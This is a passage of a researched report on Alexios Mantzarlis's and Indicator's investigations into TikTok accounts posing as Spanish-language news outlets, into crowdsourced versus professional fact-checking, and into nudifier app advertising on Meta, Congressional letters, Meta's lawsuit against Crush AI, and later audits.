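In March 2025, Mantzarlis wrote several times about TikTok accounts that posed as Spanish-language news outlets and spread false stories about immigration. He began early in the month with *TikTok creators masquerade as Spanish-language media to spread ID misinformation* (2025). Three weeks later he had listed 38 accounts, eight of which impersonated the broadcasters Telemundo and Univision, according to a newsletter passage quoted in mitú's *Spanish-Speaking Community Under Fire*. By then the accounts were claiming that green card holders could not leave the United States and return. Their videos had more than 21 million views, according to NBC News' *TikTok's Role in Immigration Misinformation* (2025).

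At least 25 of the videos imitated the voice of Univision reporter Javier Díaz. TikTok deleted them after NBC sent it the links, and had taken down all 38 accounts by the next afternoon. These details come from NBC News Clone's *How a TikTok network spreading Spanish-language immigration misinformation gained traction*, a simplified rewrite of NBC's story. Telemundo's head of digital news said that whenever her company got one fake account closed, three more appeared.

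Watching accounts in this way can show what they posted and how many views they got, but not who ran them or why. Mantzarlis was sure that the operators wanted a large audience. But because some videos attacked President Trump's immigration policy and others promised that he would rescue immigrants, Mantzarlis could not tell whether the operators had a political aim or were looking for people to scam later.

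In October 2025, after the removals, Indicator's *101 TikTok accounts masquerading as real news spread misinformation to millions* described another set of impostors with a combined 5.5 million followers. These accounts copied CNN and other outlets as well as Telemundo, so the rise from 38 accounts to 101 may reflect a broader search. TikTok again left the accounts up until someone outside the company reported them.

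### Crowdsourced and professional fact-checking

X's Community Notes, which began in 2021 as Birdwatch, publishes a user's note only if people who usually disagree with one another rate it helpful. When YouTube announced a similar feature in June 2024, Mantzarlis called it "a worthwhile experiment", but he expected partisans to use it mainly to correct their opponents, as they did on X. He also mentioned new research in which X's notes cited Twitter itself more often than any other source.

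His work treats crowdsourced and professional fact-checking as compatible. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) point out in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that Community Notes can be high quality and often rely on professional fact-checkers. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) criticises Meta for treating the two as opposites when it dropped its American fact-checking partners for a notes system. If note writers depend on fact-checkers' articles, a platform that stops funding fact-checkers may weaken its notes.

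Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues also doubt that volunteers can do the work alone. Using X's public data, which they have since extended to June 2026, they found that only about 10% of notes reach ordinary users, and that the share has been falling since May 2024. Of the contributors who started writing notes in the second half of 2023, 40% were still writing them a year later, compared with 31% of those who started in the second half of 2024.

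The three researchers tested whether publication encourages people to keep writing notes. They compared new authors whose first note scored just above the threshold for publication with those whose first note scored just below it, reasoning that only luck separates the two groups so close to the threshold. It was unclear whether publication had any encouraging effect.

Mantzarlis co-wrote an analysis that found Community Notes ineffective on Election Day in 2024. His co-author wrote for Poynter (2025) that Meta's plan to introduce a similar system within months was irresponsible, but supported crowdsourced fact-checking as one part of a larger safety programme. In a footnote to an October 2024 interview, now on Indicator, Mantzarlis disclosed that he had helped set up the partnership that Meta later ended.

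Meta's notes are harder to study than X's. Three months into the American trial, the company had not published a database of notes. For Indicator's *A first look at Meta's Community Notes*, Mantzarlis had to ask three participants for screenshots, which gave him 61 posts over four days.

In September 2026, Indicator independently checked Meta's results by looking for Community Notes on Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. It found notes on 3.0% of them, compared with 20.5% of the posts AFP had checked on X, according to Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. Meta replied that its notes appear on twice as many posts a day as fact-checks did under the old American programme, and that its system is newer than X's.

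Both claims can be true, because Meta was describing the number of notes and Indicator was describing which posts get them. The sample includes only posts that AFP chose to check, so the share of all false Instagram posts that carry a note may differ from 3%. The sample does show that Meta's volunteers rarely cover the posts that AFP's fact-checkers do. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Even on X, about four in five of the posts AFP had debunked had no note.

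## What platforms and lawmakers did, and what later audits found

Mantzarlis's reporting got companies to take down specific ads, pages and apps, and it reached Congress within a month of the January 2025 issue. It probably also contributed to Meta's decision to sue the company behind Crush AI. But thousands of new nudifier ads kept appearing on Facebook and Instagram until at least September 2026.

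### Removals after he contacted companies

The removals are the easiest of these effects to credit to Mantzarlis. In September 2024, Meta removed most of the 222 ads and 15 of the 16 Crush AI pages he had reported, and Google blocked a related app. Meta had accepted the ads and acted within days of his emails, though it might have caught some of this material by itself. The Washington Post added some pressure by featuring his first count, as Mantzarlis mentioned a week later.

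Companies responded much the same way after the merger. During an audit in early 2026, Indicator reported three apps to Google, which deleted them from its Play store for breaking its rules on sexual content. One of them, a face-swapping app that Google had rated suitable for everyone, had more than 100,000 downloads. Apple again did not respond, this time about three related apps in its store.

In June 2025, Mantzarlis wrote on Indicator that his work on Crush AI had led Meta to take down "tens of thousands of ads", but the published counts are smaller. His three Meta counts add up to 8,609, and Indicator later put the total it had identified before 11 June 2025 at "more than ten thousand". Meta may have used his leads to find many more, since by its own count Crush AI's maker had run over 87,000 ads, but he gave no figures to show this. A later Indicator article said only that its reporting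 had caused Meta and Google to remove "thousands of ads", which the published counts support.

### Letters from Congress

The January 2025 issue reached lawmakers through 404 Media, whose reporter Emanuel Maiberg published his own article on Crush AI the same day. Less than four weeks later, Senator Dick Durbin wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. The letter, which the Senate Judiciary Committee has posted, cites 404 Media in its first footnote and Faked Up in its second. The Faked Up web address ends with a tag identifying 404 Media as the referring site, so whoever drafted the letter almost certainly found the newsletter through Maiberg's link. Mantzarlis also credited Maiberg, thanking him for "being the reason legislators came across it".

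Durbin asked Meta five questions and gave it until 11 March to answer. Three concerned the methods Crush AI had used to get around enforcement. He asked how Meta checked that advertisers' profiles were legitimate, how it found and removed fake ones, and how it stopped ads from redirecting people to products it had banned.

Mantzarlis wrote that Representative Debbie Dingell had quoted his work too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Pfluger and Dingell (2024), together with 24 other members of Congress, wrote to the heads of seven technology companies on 25 November 2024, before the January issue came out. They did not name Faked Up in any of the letters. In the letter to Google, they cited a 404 Media article from that August about paid search results for nudifiers, which credited the discovery to Mantzarlis, so his finding reached them second-hand. In the letter to Meta, they asked about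 two deepfake cases before the company's Oversight Board and did not mention his September counts. Unless Dingell wrote another letter, "quoted" is too strong.

### Meta's lawsuit and promises

On 11 June 2025, Meta announced that it was suing Joy Timeline HK Limited, the company behind the nudifier Crush AI, in Hong Kong. Meta wanted to stop the company from advertising the apps on Meta's platforms, so winning would not by itself take Crush AI offline.

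In the complaint, as Duffy describes it, Meta alleged that Joy Timeline had bought its ads through at least 170 business accounts, and that more than 55 users managed the 135 or more Facebook pages where the ads appeared. Meta said the ads mainly targeted people in the United States, Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. It put its losses at $289,000, the cost of investigating the company, enforcing its rules and responding to regulators.

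In Meta's *Taking Action Against ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2025), the company also set out changes to its enforcement:

- a new classifier, meaning software trained to recognise one type of content, that could identify nudifier ads even when they contained no nudity, and a longer list of terms, phrases and emojis for its systems to look for
- matching technology to find and remove copies of banned ads more quickly
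- sharing the web addresses of nudifiers with other companies through Lantern, a programme run by an industry group called the Tech Coalition (Meta had passed on more than 3,800 since the end of March)
- using its methods against coordinated fake accounts to find whole networks of nudifier advertisers, four of which it had disrupted since January

Mantzarlis welcomed the measures but thought they were overdue. While writing about them that Wednesday, he quickly found 13 live ads for a Crush AI website and more than 100 for other nudifiers. Meta also removed those ads after he sent them to the company.

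Several others could claim some of the credit. 404 Media's *Meta sues nudify app that keeps advertising on Instagram* connected the suit to the outlet's own reporting. Earlier in June, CBS News had found hundreds of nudifier ads on Meta's platforms. *Meta Pledges Action After Hundreds of Nudifying App Ads Exposed*, an update for supporters of the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, links Meta's plan to the CBS report and the group's own campaign. The Take It Down Act had also become law in May.

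Judging by the dates, CBS News seems to have influenced the timing of Meta's announcement more than its content. Meta had started sharing nudifier addresses in March, and the ad count in its complaint ran to February, so it was already working on the problem months before the CBS report. Durbin also wrote his letter in February. Of the nudifiers it could have sued, Meta chose the network that Mantzarlis had been following since September 2024.

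None of this proves that he or Durbin prompted the suit. Meta could easily have decided on its own to investigate an advertiser with 87,000 banned ads, and the only reason it gave for suing was Joy Timeline's repeated evasion of its ad review. The evidence supports little more than Indicator's later statement that its reporting had "played a role".

No judgment or settlement seems to have become public. In July 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a non-profit that investigates large technology companies, still described the case only as a suit Meta had announced.

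Meta took a second round of action on 10 September 2025. It sent cease-and-desist notices to 46 companies that had tried to advertise nudifiers, and removed more than 5,000 ads and 96 ad accounts linked to them, according to AdNews' *Meta blocks Nudify apps* (2025).

### Audits of Meta's ads since June 2025

To check whether these measures worked, Indicator has repeatedly looked for nudifier ads that ran on Meta's platforms after a given date. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, joined the first of these audits. The weekly rates below are rough because they assume that each audit ran until the next began and that the last ended in early September 2026.

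| Ads since | Ads found | What they promoted | Approximate ads per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | 4,215 | 15 services | 320 |
| 10 September 2025 | 9,156 | 11 tools | 750 |
| 4 December 2025 | 4,431 | 13 websites and 6 apps | 360–530 |
| February 2026 | 11,336 | Websites that undress people in photos | 370–420 |

On these figures, advertising more than doubled in the autumn of 2025 and then fell by about half. But the audits covered different sets of services, and finding one more large advertiser can add thousands of ads to a total. Meta's library also drops some ads over time, so a search covering seven months will miss more of them than a search covering three, which makes the 2026 rate look lower than it was. The winter count also includes ads for services that apparently never deliver the promised nudes. Indicator believed these came from scammers who had noticed the demand.

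Indicator reported more than 25,000 nudifier ads for all of 2025. This total combines several searches, including the 10,000 or more ads from before June and over 1,000 from a separate check of sexually explicit ads. Like the earlier counts, it is a minimum.

The first audit contains better evidence about enforcement than the totals do. Meta had deleted many of the 4,215 ads before anyone asked about them, but 163 were still running a few days before publication. After Meta blocked ads for one of the websites, Indicator found that the same operator had already run 330 more through other pages and accounts. EU law requires large platforms to show who paid for an ad, yet Meta had let some advertisers give their names as "ddd" or "111". Meta was able to do better, since its disclosures for ads shown in Singapore and Taiwan were more accurate.

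The ads in that audit reached 359,547 users in the EU and the UK, where Meta publishes such figures. Indicator scaled this up by population and estimated a worldwide reach "comfortably in the seven figures". The estimate is reliable only if nudifiers advertise about equally in every country, but Crush AI, at least, focused on a few rich ones. The ads may have reached a million users worldwide, but the published data isn't enough to confirm it.

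In the 2026 audit, Indicator found that Meta had eventually removed 85.7% of the 11,336 ads and taken no action on the other 1,616. The earlier audits have no comparable percentage, so this figure can't show whether enforcement had improved. It is also a poor measure of how many people Meta protected, because an ad can run for days before Meta removes it. Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, told Indicator that by then such ads have "already run, reached users, and padded the company's revenue".

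At least 5,909 of the ads, just over half, promoted websites or publishers that Indicator had already documented and reported to Meta. Meta said in 2025 that it blocked links to nudifier websites and was getting faster at finding copycat ads. It told Indicator that the findings were another instance of criminals adapting their tactics, and that it would review the ads and act on them. Changing tactics may well explain many of the ads from new advertisers, but they are a less convincing explanation for the 5,909, because a website Meta has already heard about should be the easiest kind for it to catch.

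A smaller check by ISD is consistent with this. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026) reports over 600 identical nudifier ads shown to British users between April and July 2025. The figure doesn't allow a comparison of enforcement before and after Meta's June announcement because it covers both periods, but matching technology is meant to find identical ads.

### The Tech Transparency Project's findings

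The Tech Transparency Project looked at who had placed the ads rather than searching for known nudifiers. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, so Chinese companies that want to advertise on them go through eleven agencies approved by Meta. *Broken Promises*, which the project published in July 2026, is about one of these agencies, GatherOne.

Using disclosures required by EU law, the researchers found 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne as the advertiser and payer. Together the pages had run 30,800 ads for face-swapping and other AI apps. By downloading and testing apps, the researchers confirmed that 43 of the pages had run more than 7,600 ads for apps that could nudify women. Some of the other ads may also have been for nudifiers, because the researchers tested only free features and some apps had left the stores before they could be tested.

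Meta had removed ads from 179 of the 210 pages for breaking its rules on sexual content, but at least two dozen of the pages kept advertising afterwards. One page ran 340 more ads after Meta removed an earlier one under its child sexual exploitation policy.

The two organisations seem to have counted mostly different ads. Indicator could connect only about 40 of its 11,336 ads to GatherOne, based on similar names. The small overlap between two careful searches of the same library suggests that both missed many ads.

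The project also offered an explanation for Meta's leniency. Meta earned $18.35 billion from China in 2024. Reuters, citing internal documents, reported that the company attributed about 19% of its Chinese revenue to scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Reuters also reported that Meta did not act immediately when its automated systems flagged ads from its Chinese agencies. Indicator added in *Supercharge your skills for 2026* that the nudifier ads it had found often listed Chinese companies. Money is a plausible motive, but the Reuters figure covers all banned advertising, and nudifiers may be a tiny part of it.

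Meta did not answer the project's questions, but it told Bloomberg that it takes "aggressive steps" against nudifiers and that agencies and other advertisers who break its rules risk financial penalties and losing their accounts. GatherOne said it had suspended new applications from advertisers of nudifiers, face-swapping apps and AI girlfriends.

By 2026, members of Congress could draw on research besides Indicator's. Ossoff (2026) wrote to Zuckerberg in April about nudifiers advertised on Meta's products. In August, Warner (2026) relied on the Tech Transparency Project when he complained about ads that contained AI-generated sexual images of children and, in some cases, led to nudifiers. He pointed out that people could still see the ads in Meta's library but could not report them, because the library has no reporting tool for ads that have stopped running. According to Ars Technica's *This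 is the AI men actually use* (2026), the project eventually counted 332 such ads, and Meta took days to remove them.

The project also investigated app stores, which Mantzarlis had been writing to since 2024. *TTP Report* (2026), a January press release from the project's parent organisation, Campaign for Accountability, lists 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could make nonconsensual sexualised images of women. In April, the organisation said that the stores' search suggestions and ads sometimes led users to such apps.

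Android Authority (2026) reports that the April investigation covered 18 apps in Apple's store and 20 in Google's, which together had 483 million downloads and $122 million in revenue. These totals probably include downloads and spending by many people who used a face-swapping or photo-editing app for something harmless. Apple, which had not replied to Mantzarlis in 2024, removed 15 apps this time and contacted the makers of six others, according to Shopifreaks' *Apple and Google promoted nudify deepfake apps* (2026).

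### Traffic to nudifier websites

Nudifiers rely on larger companies for more than advertising. Lakatos and Mantzarlis, in *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, reviewed 85 nudifier websites by hand in 2025 and inspected their source code. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of them, and 53 let users log in with a Google account. Some took card payments through PayPal, Coinbase or Telegram, directly or through an intermediary. The work led to a threat of a lawsuit in the United Arab Emirates.

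WIRED's coverage of the study said the sites together averaged 18.5 million visitors a month over six months and might be making up to $36 million a year. The audience figure makes sense only as a monthly one, because ten of the leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025 alone. The revenue figure is the top of an outsiders' estimate and deserves less weight than the hosting data, which anyone can check in the sites' code.

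According to Indicator, the October total for the ten sites was 4% higher than six months earlier. That change is within the likely error of a traffic estimate, so the safer conclusion is that the audience had not shrunk. ClothOff's main site had 1.98 million visits that month, more than twice its monthly average for December 2024 to May 2025 but less than half the 4.4 million a month Mantzarlis reported in his first issue.

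Better enforcement by Meta would probably not have changed these numbers much. The nudifiers that advertise on Facebook and Instagram tend to be small, with tens of thousands of visits a month. Indicator found that the most popular nudifiers get many of their users from adult websites and content creators, and appear to have many repeat customers.
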